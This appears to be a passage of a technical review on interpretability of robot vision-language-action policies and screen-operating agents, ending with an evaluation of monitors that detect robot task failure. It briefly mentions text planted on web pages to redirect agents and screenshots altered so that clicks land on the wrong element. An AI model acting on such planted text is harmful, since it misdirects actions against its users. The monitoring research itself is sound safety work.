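Grant and colleagues propose that the backbone selects the goal and the expert generates the movement. They tested this split most directly in SmolVLA, where injecting activations into the expert gave an override rate of 78.6%, compared with 25.6% for the backbone. The expert injections sent the arm to wrong places, while the backbone injections mostly made it stall until time ran out.

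Some of this gap would appear in almost any network, because the expert is closer to the output. The stalling also doesn't match the proposal's prediction. If the backbone held the source task's goal and the injection transferred it, the arm should have started on that task.

In SmolVLA, the injections replaced only what each layer's MLP adds to the residual stream and left the rest of the stream intact. In a separate experiment, patching only the MLP outputs in early layers restored the instructed task in 0 of 50 episodes, while patching the full residual stream restored it in 44 of 50. The 25.6% may therefore be low because the injection missed the instruction, and it is weak evidence about whether the backbone holds the goal.

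Probes give the proposal modest support. In SmolVLA, a probe on the expert recovered 58% as much of the robot's state as a reference predictor given the true state, while a probe on the backbone recovered 13%. In $\pi_{0.5}$, probes on the backbone identified which Goal task the robot was doing with up to 76.4% accuracy. The expert's best layer reached 66.4%, so the expert also contains considerable information about the goal.

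That information may have no effect at such a late stage. At layer 17 of $\pi_{0.5}$'s expert, the researchers replaced only the 20 dimensions out of 1,024 that best separated the tasks. The robot carried on with its own task in every episode for three task pairs, and in 67% of episodes for a fourth. They interpret this as evidence that goal and movement occupy separate dimensions. However, replacing the 15 dimensions most related to movement had equally little effect. Perhaps neither small set affects the output much, and a comparison with random dimensions would help distinguish these explanations.

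Edits to the backbone give better evidence. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of function words of the same length, then tried to restore the goal by changing the activations at one backbone layer. A patch inserts the average activations recorded under the true instruction. A gap edit adds the average difference in activations between the two instructions at each position, and a direction edit adds one shared vector at all instruction positions. The table shows successful episodes for the chosen task.

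| Edit | $\pi_{0.5}$ | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (filler only) | 12/150 | 0/50 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| None (true instruction) | 139/150 | 46/50 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| Patch | 137/150 | 44/50 | – | – | – |
| Gap at each position | – | 26/50 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
| One direction | 113/150 | 0/150 | – | – | – |
| Random vector | 6/150 | 0/150 | 3/90 | 10/100 | 6/30 |
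| Edit for another task | 2/150 | 1/150 | 0/90 | 0/100 | 0/30 |

Unlike the replay in the expert, these edits leave the rest of the network to process the scene and compute a movement. They succeed in four of the five models, and the tests with random vectors rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect. The edits fail in OpenVLA-OFT, but the team didn't report the full patch for that model, so the failure may be due to the kind of edit used.

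Still, editing the instruction's positions in an early layer is close to restoring the instruction itself. In $\pi_{0.5}$ the successful edits were at layers 2 and 5, where the vectors may hold little more than the meaning of the words. The network could match them to an object at any later point. The team found no working edit at layers 9 and 13, which is the most informative result. By then the other positions had probably already received the information they needed from the instruction, which fits with visual tokens absorbing it in the middle of the backbone.

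The edits also came from runs of the same task in the same scene, with no competing instruction. Grant and colleagues did not test whether an edit for "red" can override the word "blue", or whether the edit still works after someone moves the red block. The counterfactual pairs with household objects fill part of this gap, and they change the proposed division. In the new division, the backbone selects and locates the object, and the expert turns that location into a path.

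A practical rule that Grant and colleagues draw from the split is therefore risky. They suggest that if an arm moves confidently to the wrong place, the fault is in the expert, and if it never commits to a movement, the fault is in the backbone. But Jiang and colleagues' robots moved confidently to the wrong object when the instruction named a different one, and that error could easily have come from the backbone's choice of target.

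### Five ways to corrupt an instruction

Wulff and Cangelosi looked for the effects of language inside the action modules of $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of the LIBERO Long tasks and corrupted the instructions in five ways:

- replacing a noun or verb with a synonym
- replacing it with a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
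- naming an object that is not in the scene
- deleting the instruction

They then restored the clean activations one layer at a time and measured the change in the flow-matching loss.

This takes a separate run for every layer or position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the loss:

$$\text{effect}(\ell)\approx(a_\ell^{\text{clean}}-a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}})^{\top}\,\nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}}\mathcal M$$

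Here $a_\ell$ denotes the activations at layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal M$ is the loss. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, but it assumes the loss changes linearly between the two sets of activations. If the loss were $(a-1)^2$, with $a$ at 0 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean one, the slope at 0 would be −2 and the estimated effect −4. The true effect would be zero, because the loss is 1 in both runs.

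Attribution patching estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with activation patching results for GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 for $\pi_{0.5}$, which is indistinguishable from none. With reversed directions, activation patching found a large effect at several $\pi_{0.5}$ layers where attribution patching predicted almost none. The detailed map of $\pi_{0.5}$ warrants caution because it comes mainly from attribution patching, and the team checked only selected layers with the slower activation patching.

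With that qualification, the two models differ in the layers where language matters most. In GR00T, the effects were largest in roughly the first ten of 32 layers, especially layers 3, 5 and 7 when directions were reversed. In $\pi_{0.5}$, they were largest in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. Changing nouns had a larger effect than changing verbs in GR00T, while changing verbs had a slightly larger effect in $\pi_{0.5}$. In GR00T, naming an absent object had about the same estimated effect as using a synonym, which suggests that the prediction depends little on whether the named object is present.

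The experiments on $\pi_{0.5}$ intervene on different things, so the early effects need not conflict with the late layers at which its expert receives the target's location. Wulff and Cangelosi changed the expert's own activations and measured any change in loss, however it arose. A small change in an early layer can affect everything after it. *Causal Analysis* replaced what the expert receives from the backbone and measured whether the path moved toward another object, which is closer to a test of goal selection.

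The loss also can't show whether the model understood the changed words, because its target is always the original demonstration. If the instruction is changed to "right" and the model correctly reaches right, its loss rises because the demonstrator reached left, and a confused model may have the same loss. The predictions come from recorded scenes without rollouts, so the results don't measure how often a corruption would make the robot fail or choose a different object. They identify layers in the action module that respond to language, but the choice may already have been made in the backbone.

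### Language-model tools on robot architectures

*The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Goyal, 2026) argues that many of these tools depend on features of language models, including a single residual stream, similar layers throughout, one forward pass per output and a target token that researchers can check. It sorts VLAs into seven types and finds that each type lacks two to six of seven such features. The tools still return plausible numbers, but they may not mean what they would in a language model.

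A language model computes each token in one pass, so restoring its final activations restores the output exactly. A flow-matching expert takes ten passes starting from random noise, and Grant and colleagues did not control that noise in their simulated injections. Scoring is also harder in robot policies, because Wulff and Cangelosi had no correct answer token to score, only a demonstrated movement that stops being right once the instruction changes.

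GR00T's layers also differ in their access to the instruction, which may partly explain a peak at a particular layer. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the expert uses each backbone layer's keys and values. The last layer's keys and values are computed from the previous layer's output, so the expert never uses the last layer's own output. An intervention on that output can therefore look harmless simply because the expert doesn't receive it.

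This affects one of Grant and colleagues' results with SAEs, which rewrite activations as a few features. They trained more than 520 SAEs and tested whether a robot could still work with the rewritten activations. Some SAEs handled each position separately, and others averaged the positions first. With the averaged version in $\pi_{0.5}$'s backbone, the robot failed when the early layers were rewritten but succeeded 60–85% of the time for layers 14 to 17. The researchers attribute this to late activations being similar across positions. A simpler explanation for at least the last layer is that its output no longer reaches the action.

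Averaging is a choice that language-model researchers can often make without much thought. In a robot policy, the action positions stand for successive moments of a movement, and giving them all the same vector may erase its timing. The effect on success varied widely:

| Model | Without SAE | Each position separately | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
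| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 expert | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| SmolVLA expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |

The results also depended on how the researchers put the SAE's output back. In these tests, the output completely replaced the original activations. When they kept the originals and added only the intended edit, success with the averaged version in one OpenVLA-OFT test rose from 0% to 73.3%. The collapse was therefore partly due to what the replacement discards, rather than how the policy represents its task.

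In the original OpenVLA, SAEs failed for another reason. They reproduced 87–96% of the variation in the activations, yet inserting one at any layer but the last reduced task success to zero. A small error in an activation can make the model choose a different action bin, which then affects the tokens that follow. OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same kind of backbone but no bins, could reach 99.2% success with SAEs. An SAE's failure in a robot policy may therefore be better evidence about the action format than about the layer where it was inserted.

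## Agents that operate screens

A robot policy outputs a stream of small movements and receives new camera images while the arm is still moving, so it can turn the arm back if it is heading for the wrong block. A computer-use agent takes fewer, larger steps. It receives a screenshot, often writes a few sentences of reasoning, and names an operation, such as a click, and a location on the screen. A click on the wrong button has usually taken effect by the time the next screenshot arrives.

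Each token the model writes takes another pass through the language backbone, so a decision can be spread over many passes, even in systems that write little more than a location. In *PixelOne*, Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied two such systems and counted an average of about 11 passes per click for UI-Venus-2-9B and 35 for GUI-Owl-1.5.

### One step on an expenses page

Suppose an agent's task is "Decline Mara's hotel request". The page lists a taxi, a hotel and a train ticket in separate rows, each with an Approve and a Decline button. The agent writes "The hotel is in the second row, so I will decline that one" and then "click(1184, 412)".

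The agent has chosen an element (the Decline button in the hotel row), an operation (a click) and a point inside the button. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) points out that screenshot-based control tends to merge the choice of object and operation with the question of what evidence will confirm that the action worked. These choices can also go wrong in different ways. A click at (1184, 356) might decline the taxi, while one at (1184, 431) might be meant for the right button but land just below it. If the hotel row were below the visible part of the page, the agent would need to scroll before the button had screen coordinates.

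In this example, the agent chooses the row and the operation in its reasoning, before it writes any coordinates. If it wrote only coordinates, its choice of button could be split between the two numbers. The Decline buttons are all in one column, so the x-coordinate, 1184, distinguishes Decline from Approve, and the y-coordinate, 412, distinguishes the hotel from the taxi. A researcher who patched activations only at the first coordinate might find where the agent chose Decline but miss where it chose the hotel.

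### Writing coordinates or reading out a location

Some systems compute the click from the model's activations and never write coordinates. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Actor*, put a special token where the coordinates would go. A small network turns that token's final-layer vector into $z$, and another turns the vision encoder's vector for each patch $i$ into $z_i$. The score of a patch is

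$$\alpha_i=\frac{z^{\top}z_i}{\sqrt d}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The highest-scoring patches show where to click.

PixelOne compares the backbone's visual tokens with a vector computed after the instruction, selects one patch of 32 by 32 pixels, and then a pixel inside it. *Seg2Click* (Wang and Huang, 2026) predicts the whole clickable region and clicks the centre of its largest connected part. *GUI-AIMA* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2025) trains the backbone's attention from an added token to the image so that it falls on the target.

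The table gives the percentage of clicks that landed inside the target's box. ScreenSpot and ScreenSpot-v2 cover phones, desktops and websites. ScreenSpot-Pro covers professional software with crowded, high-resolution screens, and OSWorld-G covers desktop use. Tian and colleagues ran every system except GUI-Actor, whose scores come from its developers.

| System | Location | ScreenSpot | v2 | Pro | OSWorld-G |
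|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-2-9B | written | 93.3 | 96.2 | 72.0 | 78.2 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | written | 91.7 | 94.0 | 69.6 | 70.0 |
| PixelOne-Pro-35B | read out | 91.7 | 94.5 | 72.0 | 76.9 |
| Seg2Click-9B | read out | 92.1 | 94.4 | 55.3 | 59.8 |
| GUI-AIMA-3B | read out | 88.7 | 91.7 | 53.9 | 66.1 |
| GUI-Actor-7B | read out | 88.3 | 89.5 | 40.7 | – |

A system that writes coordinates has the highest average, 85.0% against 83.8% for PixelOne, but PixelOne is faster, taking 0.43 seconds per click against 0.58. The systems also differ in size and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of writing coordinates.

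Comparisons with matched training disagree about whether GUI-Actor is more accurate than models that write coordinates. Wu and colleagues trained coordinate-writing models on the same data and the same Qwen2-VL-7B backbone as GUI-Actor, and the better one scored 15.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with GUI-Actor's 40.7%. Wang and Huang used the newer Qwen3.5-0.8B, and their coordinate-writing version hit 53 more of 1,581 targets than a reproduction of GUI-Actor. Seg2Click hit 24 more than the coordinate-writing version.

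The difference in starting models probably explains much of this reversal. Without further training, Qwen2-VL-7B scores 1.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro and Qwen3.5-4B scores 55.0%, so the newer family can already produce usable coordinates.

Seg2Click's lead of 24 clicks is about 1.5 percentage points, which is small for this kind of benchmark. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, found that changing the training seed could shift accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 by up to 2.6 points. Scoring by boxes also rejects some clicks that work, such as a click on a product's title when the box surrounds its picture and both open the same page. The researchers estimate that this lowers models' scores on ScreenSpot-v2 by 0.2 to 1.8 points. About one in five rejected clicks had the intended result on one live web application, and about one in three did on another.

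### Wrong element or bad aim

PixelOne's readout chooses a patch and then a pixel, which helps show which step causes more errors. On ScreenSpot-Pro, one 35-billion-parameter version made 691 errors in 1,581 cases. In 506 of them, it chose a patch that contained no part of the target. In the other 185, it chose a patch that contained part of the target but then a pixel outside the target.

An agent may identify the right button but select a patch just beside it. In an analysis of GUI-AIMA, 158 misses on ScreenSpot-Pro would have counted as hits if the target's box had been one patch larger on each dimension, and another 148 if it had been up to five patches larger. Some of these were probably poor aim, but on a crowded toolbar a click a few patches away may land on another button, so distance alone can't distinguish poor aim from choosing the wrong element. *V2P* (2025) describes a similar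 mixture of errors in attention-based systems, which can be distracted by the background or confuse an element's centre with its edge.

### What a successful readout shows

Wu and colleagues also froze the Qwen2-VL-7B backbone and trained only the new readout, which has about 100 million parameters. This version scored 22.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 1.6% for the original model, which wrote out coordinates. The frozen model evidently had information about the target that it could not turn into correct coordinates. But on the easier ScreenSpot, the frozen version scored 73.5%, below the 85.1% of the fully trained model that writes coordinates.

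This result does not show that the backbone had already located the target. GUI-Actor's patch vectors come from the vision encoder, which does not receive the instruction. The vector $z$ might contain only a description, such as "the Decline button next to the word hotel". The readout, which is outside the backbone, would then find the location by comparing $z$ with the patches.

The same explanation could apply to PixelOne when the image comes before the instruction, because its visual tokens then contain nothing about the instruction. In Seg2Click, a vector containing the instruction scales and shifts the image features identically at every position, so the location may first appear in the decoder that follows. GUI-AIMA reads the location from attention inside the backbone, but it trains the whole model to put attention on that location. Its attention maps are therefore weak evidence of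 how an ordinary agent that writes coordinates finds a button.

These readouts are early only in that they come before the model writes any coordinates. GUI-Actor uses the final layer, after the model has chosen the operation and written the word "click".

In some versions of GUI-Actor, a separate VLM called a verifier makes the final choice of element. It checks up to 20 candidate locations marked on the screenshot and selects the first it classifies as correct. Adding the verifier raised the frozen version's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 22.9% to 35.8%. The readout had often included the right element among its candidates without ranking it first.

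### Attention before the first coordinate

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Before Decoding?*, argue that coordinate-writing models choose their target before they write anything. They measured how the last position in the sequence distributes its attention over the screenshot, averaged over all layers. Let $a_t(i)$ be the weight on visual token $i$ at step $t$, and $p_i$ that token's position on the screen. The centre and spread of attention are

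$$\mu_t=\sum_i a_t(i)\,p_i,\qquad \sigma_t^2=\sum_i a_t(i)\,\|p_i-\mu_t\|^2$$

Step 0 is the pass over the prompt, called prefill, and step 1 is the first pass after the model has written a token. If attention splits equally between two buttons at 0.2 and 0.8 of the screen's width, its centre is at 0.5, where there may be nothing to click, and its spread is 0.09. If all the attention then moves to one button, the spread falls to zero.

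In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention was spread over several candidate targets during prefill and narrowed sharply at the first decoding step. When the final click was wrong, the centre of attention stayed far from the correct target through all the later steps. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model chooses its target during prefill and only refines that choice while writing the coordinates.

The measurements fit a choice made after prefill at least as well. Attention was still spread over several candidates at the end of prefill and narrowed one pass later. However, averaging over layers could hide a choice that the deepest layers had already made. The persistent distance in wrong answers is not surprising, since a model that is about to click the wrong button will probably attend to that button regardless of when it chose it. Each new token can also attend to the stored visual tokens, so the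 architecture allows the target to change after prefill.

Lin and colleagues also tested a remedy that processes the prompt a second time, with results from the first pass placed in front of it. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 65.8% to 70.1% when they carried over the visual tokens that had received the most attention. It reached 69.1% with randomly chosen visual tokens, so most of the gain did not depend on finding the likely target. Reusing the first pass's visual tokens without a second pass gave 66.0%.

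A simple explanation for the improvement is the order of the input. In these models the screenshot comes before the instruction, so its visual tokens can't use the instruction on the first pass. They can on the second pass, because the first pass's copy of the instruction comes earlier in the sequence. If this is the cause, the improvement doesn't show when the original model chose its target.

### Supplying the wrong operation

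The most direct intervention among these studies changes the operation given to the model. Chauhan and Ilyasov (2026), in *Decoupling What from Where*, fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B to write the location of the next action on an Android phone. In one version, they added a learned vector for the correct operation to the text tokens, then changed that vector after training. The table shows the percentage of predictions whose distance from the recorded location was within a tenth of the screen's normalised size.

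| Operation supplied | All actions | Clicks only |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 27.5 | 31.0 |
| none (vector set to zero) | 24.8 | 28.8 |
| click and scroll swapped | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| shifted, with clicks labelled as typing | 5.4 | 0.6 |

The operation clearly affects where this model clicks, and a wrong operation lowers its score much more than a missing one. Swipes start in different places from taps, so a model told to scroll may score low because it gives a sensible location for a scroll, not because it has lost the ability to find things. The typing result is more artificial, because the training data placed every typing action in the top left corner of the screen.

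That quirk also explains why supplying the operation seemed to help at first. Three of five methods for supplying it scored five to seven points higher than a model that received no operation. When Chauhan and Ilyasov removed the typing actions and retrained, the model without the operation improved by almost seven points, and none of the methods clearly beat it on this measure.

A separate classifier predicted the operation from the instruction, with and without the screenshot, as a test of how much the choice depends on the image. Adding the screenshot raised its macro-F1, an average score across operations with a maximum of 1, by 0.414 on the phone tasks. On web tasks from the Mind2Web dataset, the gain was only 0.009 because the instructions name the action, so an agent could choose the operation there from the text alone.

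### Separate planners and click-locators

Some agents use one model to plan and another to find where to click. The planner sends its plan as text, so a researcher can read the plan and replace either model separately. The wording of the plan determines which model chooses the element. If the planner writes "click Decline in the hotel row", it has chosen the element and the second model only has to find it. If it writes "decline the request", the second model has to choose the row.

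Wu and colleagues tested such a system on 49 Windows tasks, with GPT-4o, now an old model, as the planner. The system completed six tasks (12.2%) when GUI-Actor located the clicks and two (4.0%) with a locator that wrote coordinates. This suggests that the locator matters, but the difference is too small to measure how much. Supplying correct plans in one test and correct clicks in another would show how many of the remaining failures came from each stage.

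TACTILE reduces the model's need to locate elements on the screen. It gives the agent a list of interface elements, drawn where possible from the information that software provides for screen readers, and the agent can select an element by name. With TACTILE, the Codex agent's success rate on desktop tasks rose from 41.1% to 50.0%. The tool also helps the agent check whether an action worked, so better locating may account for only part of the gain.

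A correct plan can still lead to an action on the wrong object. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives that name to cases in which the agent intends to act on one element but its coordinates belong to another. The model may have misread the screen, someone may have altered the screenshot before the model received it, or the screen may have changed before the click arrived. In the last two cases, the model's choice can be correct for the screenshot it received. Its activations would show an agent declining the hotel request, even if the click went elsewhere.

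### Untested links between reasoning and clicks

Direct tests of where screen agents choose an element seem scarce. None of these studies patches activations between two instructions for the same screenshot, or switches off attention heads to see whether the click moves to a different button. The robot experiments mostly test policies that output movements and write no reasoning, so the layer at which $\pi_{0.5}$ locates a block is weak evidence of where a screen agent chooses between two buttons.

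It is also unclear whether an agent's written reasoning determines its click. In *Visual Confused Deputy*, a text-matching model compared 200 pieces of reasoning with their instructions and ranked the right pairing above a wrong one 96.5% of the time. The reasoning was therefore about the right task, but the agent might have made the same click without it. Chauhan and Ilyasov test this more directly with a model variant that received the operation as a word in the prompt. A wrong word lowered its score from 31.2% to about 8%. However, the researchers supplied the word instead of having the model write it, and the model had learned in training that the word was always correct.

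On the expenses page, a researcher could keep the task and screenshot the same but change the written reasoning to name the taxi row instead of the hotel row. If the agent then clicked the taxi row, that would show that the written reasoning can steer the click. In normal runs, though, the agent might choose a row first and then describe that choice in its reasoning. To test that, the researcher could leave the reasoning about the hotel in place and replace the activations at the task's tokens with those from a run that asked for the taxi. A click on the taxi row would show that information about the target can affect the click without passing through the written reasoning.

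The way a model receives its inputs can affect the results of such experiments. In an early version of their study, Chauhan and Ilyasov passed Qwen2-VL a sequence of vectors instead of token numbers so that they could replace one of the vectors. Accuracy fell from 39.0% to 29.8%. They traced the loss to the software, which appears to have dropped the two-dimensional positions of the image tokens without warning. The loss disappeared when they replaced the vector another way. They had first interpreted it as evidence that giving the model the operation reduced accuracy.

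## Where monitors have been placed and how well they work

A monitor runs alongside an agent and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. It can read the agent's inputs, activations or outputs. The activations it reads only need to correlate reliably with faults, not cause the agent's action, so a monitor that works well at layer 20 is weak evidence that the agent decides anything there. The model's structure is stronger evidence of what a monitor can detect. If part of the model never receives the instruction, a monitor that reads only that part can't detect a fault that depends on the instruction.

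So far, researchers have mostly tested monitors on robots that fail at their task. They have also tried to detect harmful requests and text planted on a web page to redirect an agent.

### The same robot runs, watched from three places

The most direct comparison of monitors comes from Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*. They fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on tasks from VLABench, a simulated benchmark, and ran every monitor on the same 600 attempts at six of those tasks, where half of the attempts had failed.

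Their own monitor estimates how much of the task remains. It is a linear probe on the backbone's activations, averaged over all token positions, and it needs only successful demonstrations for training. At step $t$ of a demonstration that lasts $T$ steps, the probe's target is $1-t/T$. When the robot runs, the monitor compares the probe's estimate $\hat\zeta_t$ with a schedule based on $\mu$, the average length of a successful run:

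$$s_t=\hat\zeta_t-\Big(1-\frac{t}{\mu}\Big)$$

Suppose successful runs take 200 steps on average. At step 150, 0.25 of the task should remain. If the probe's estimate is 0.6, the score is the difference, 0.35, which means the robot is well behind schedule.

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) introduced two of the rival monitors, both trained on failed attempts as well as successful ones. SAFE-MLP scores each step separately and adds up the scores, while SAFE-LSTM uses a small recurrent network to process the steps in order. FAIL-Detect and one part of FIPER measure how unusual the data look compared with successful runs. FIPER's other part measures uncertainty in the predicted actions, and STAC measures how well successive plans agree.

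The table shows each monitor's AUROC for telling failed attempts from successful ones, using the monitor's highest score during each attempt. For the last column, the researchers trained on three of the six tasks and tested on the other three, in all 20 combinations.

| What it reads | Monitor | All tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | FAIL-Detect (image version) | 0.881 | 0.667 |
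| | FIPER (novelty) | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| Activations | FAIL-Detect (activation version) | 0.904 | 0.634 |
| | SAFE-MLP | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| | SAFE-LSTM | 0.923 | 0.859 |
| | Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.900 |
| Predicted actions | FIPER (uncertainty) | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| | STAC | 0.477 | 0.482 |

On familiar tasks, the image monitors do nearly as well as the activation monitors. On unseen tasks, the image monitors fall to about 0.66, while the best activation monitors stay near 0.90. The activation version of FAIL-Detect falls as far as the image monitors, because it measures novelty and a new task scores as novel even when the robot is doing it well. What a monitor measures therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it uses images or activations.

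The same progress probe trained on PaliGemma, the VLM from which $\pi_{0.5}$ was built, reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 on $\pi_{0.5}$. Training on robot actions helped, but most of the signal was already present in a VLM that had never controlled a robot.

Elapsed time may also explain some of the progress probe's performance on whole attempts. The score $s_t$ rises with time regardless of the probe's output. If the probe always answered 0.5, a successful run ending at step 200 would peak at 0.5, and a failed run ending at step 400 would peak at 1.5. Failed attempts often continue until a time limit, so a monitor that used only elapsed time might do well, but the comparison doesn't include one. When the researchers scored individual moments instead of whole attempts, the progress probe's AUROC on all tasks was 0.788, lower than that of both image monitors (0.857 and 0.850).

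A monitor with an AUROC above 0.9 can still miss many failures. With the threshold set so that 5% of successful attempts triggered an alarm, the progress probe detected 19% of failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end, while SAFE-LSTM detected 37% and 72%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real arm, with 20 attempts at each of six tasks. They report an average of 0.78 for the progress probe on individual moments, the highest of any monitor. However, its six task scores average 0.72, below the 0.76 average for the activation version of FAIL-Detect. The image monitors score 0.51 and 0.63, and the action monitors 0.46 and 0.59. The activation monitors score highest, but the numbers are unstable. On a task that involved pouring coffee beans, the progress probe scored 0.26 when its training included that task and 0.84 when it didn't.

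The progress probe has a clearer advantage in speed. It adds 0.026 milliseconds per step because it uses activations the policy has already computed. Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter VLM that judges progress from video, takes 550 milliseconds. Robometer reached an AUROC of 0.922 after fine-tuning on successes and failures.

### Which layer to read

The original SAFE detectors read the final layer. In OpenVLA, they read the vector from which the model computes the scores for its next action token, and in $\pi_0$, they read the action expert's last vector before the predicted direction of movement. Gu and colleagues compared these detectors with monitors that use only the model's outputs. On unseen LIBERO tasks, SAFE-MLP reached an AUROC of 0.735 with OpenVLA, while four measures of uncertainty in the action tokens ranged from 0.500 to 0.538.

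The token probabilities are computed from the same final vector, so they can't contain any information about the coming failure that the vector lacks, and they discard much of what it contains. A model can assign a high probability to the robot's next small movement while the robot heads for the wrong place, which may be why token uncertainty predicts failure so poorly. Monitors that compare successive plans did better. The best of them averaged 0.737 on unseen tasks across the three combinations of model and benchmark where it applied. SAFE-MLP averaged 0.780 across those three and OpenVLA.

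Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tested whether the layer matters by training the same detector on the action-token activations from each of OpenVLA's 32 layers in turn. Layers 20 to 31 generally gave better and steadier results than early ones, but there was no sharp peak, and the good layers were within about three percentage points of one another. An average over all layers did as well as the best single layer or better. With this average, balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged) was 85.2% on familiar tasks and 83.4% on unseen ones.

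The flat curve is unsurprising because the residual stream can keep a sign of the failure readable long after it first appears, whether or not later layers use it. The result is convenient for building a monitor, but it is weak evidence of where the failure begins.

The training labels made a much larger difference. The usual approach labels every step of a failed attempt as a failure, including the many steps before anything went wrong. Park and colleagues instead required only that the highest score $s_t$ in a failed attempt $f$ exceed the highest score in a successful attempt $g$ by a margin $m$:

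$$\mathcal L=\max\Big(0,\; m-\max_t s_t^{(f)}+\max_t s_t^{(g)}\Big)$$

If the two peaks are 0.7 and 0.4 and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.7, and training pushes the peaks further apart. A second term encourages scores to stay high after their sharpest rise. With otherwise identical settings, this method beat uniform labels by 19.4 points on OpenVLA and 18.6 on $\pi_0$. On average, its alarms came slightly before the start of the failure, as labeled by GPT-5.2 from the whole video. On unseen OpenVLA tasks, SAFE-MLP's alarms came an average of 27% of the episode's length after that point.

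*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VLA-TuG, a detector that reads activations from the backbone instead of the action positions. It uses layer 18 of $\pi_{0.5}$ and layer 16 of GR00T N1.7, and averages the activations separately over each camera's tokens and the instruction's tokens. The paper does not compare layers systematically.

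In $\pi_{0.5}$, VLA-TuG appears to read the output of the last of the backbone's 18 layers. This is an odd choice, because the action expert doesn't use that output, so it seems to have no effect on the movement. The monitor still detects failures. The researchers counted a failure as detected only if the alarm came before the mistake, and measured the area under the curve of detections against false alarms, for false-alarm rates up to 40%. Alarms unrelated to failure would score about 20 out of 100. With $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO, VLA-TuG scored 75.1 on familiar tasks and 47.9 on unseen ones, compared with 75.5 and 34.9 for SAFE-LSTM.

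Scores were much lower on a real arm running GR00T. VLA-TuG reached 47.6 on familiar tasks but only 25.8 on unseen ones, and SAFE-LSTM reached 25.1. Predicting failures is still close to guesswork for new tasks on a physical robot.

### An AUROC of 0.972 and three warnings per episode

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle. This lowered OpenVLA's success on five LIBERO tasks from 57 to 17 episodes in 100. They recorded one vector per step from inside the MLP of layer 8, 10 or 16, and trained a linear probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. At layer 16, the probe's AUROC was 0.972. A monitor that measured how much the predicted action varied when the image shifted slightly scored 0.496.

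On clean episodes, which are those without the rectangle, the same probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per episode. These results measure different things, so they need not conflict.

The AUROC compares steps within failed episodes that had the rectangle, while the warnings come from clean episodes. Episodes also have many steps, so warnings can be active on few of them and still interrupt the robot about three times per task. With an AUROC of 0.972, on average 2.8% of the other steps score higher than a step just before a failure, or about 11 steps in 400. Warnings were active for 2.63% of clean steps. In a clean episode of 400 steps, that would be 10 or 11 steps, and 3.32 warnings would last about three steps each.

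Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from the same clean runs, so some clean steps will exceed it however good the probe is. A stricter threshold would produce fewer warnings but miss more failures, and the AUROC doesn't show how many. Some of the warnings may have been right, since 43 of the 100 clean episodes in the main test failed.

The AUROC of 0.972 probably overstates the probe's performance too. The probe's training and test episodes used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Steps just before a failure also tend to come late in an episode, so the probe may partly detect how late a step is. When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

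Layer 8 scored 0.952 and layer 10 scored 0.801. The researchers recorded each layer in a separate set of runs, so the lower score isn't good evidence that layer 10 is a bad place for a monitor.

### What an alarm means

SAFE and Hide-and-Seek choose their thresholds by conformal prediction, which limits the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm. In its simplest form, the researcher takes the highest score from each of $n$ successful runs and sorts these peaks from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold is the peak at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. With 19 runs and $\alpha=0.2$, the threshold is the 16th peak. The peak of a new successful run is equally likely to fall at any of 20 positions in the ranking, and only the top four are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 20%.

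The guarantee requires the new run to be of the same kind as the 19. When Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated their detector for 20% false alarms on simulated tasks, the actual rate averaged 19.2% on familiar tasks and 37.2% on unseen ones. With a threshold that changes during the run, as in SAFE, the rates were 18.0% and 30.7%.

They also used a stricter procedure that sets both a limit on false alarms and a minimum for early detection, and returns no threshold if the data can't support both. With a limit of 20% false alarms and a minimum of 35% early detection, it returned a threshold in 7 of 14 experiments. All seven thresholds met both requirements on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, five stayed within the false-alarm limit and four reached the detection minimum. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the procedure returned a threshold in fewer than half of the experiments for every detection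 minimum they tried.

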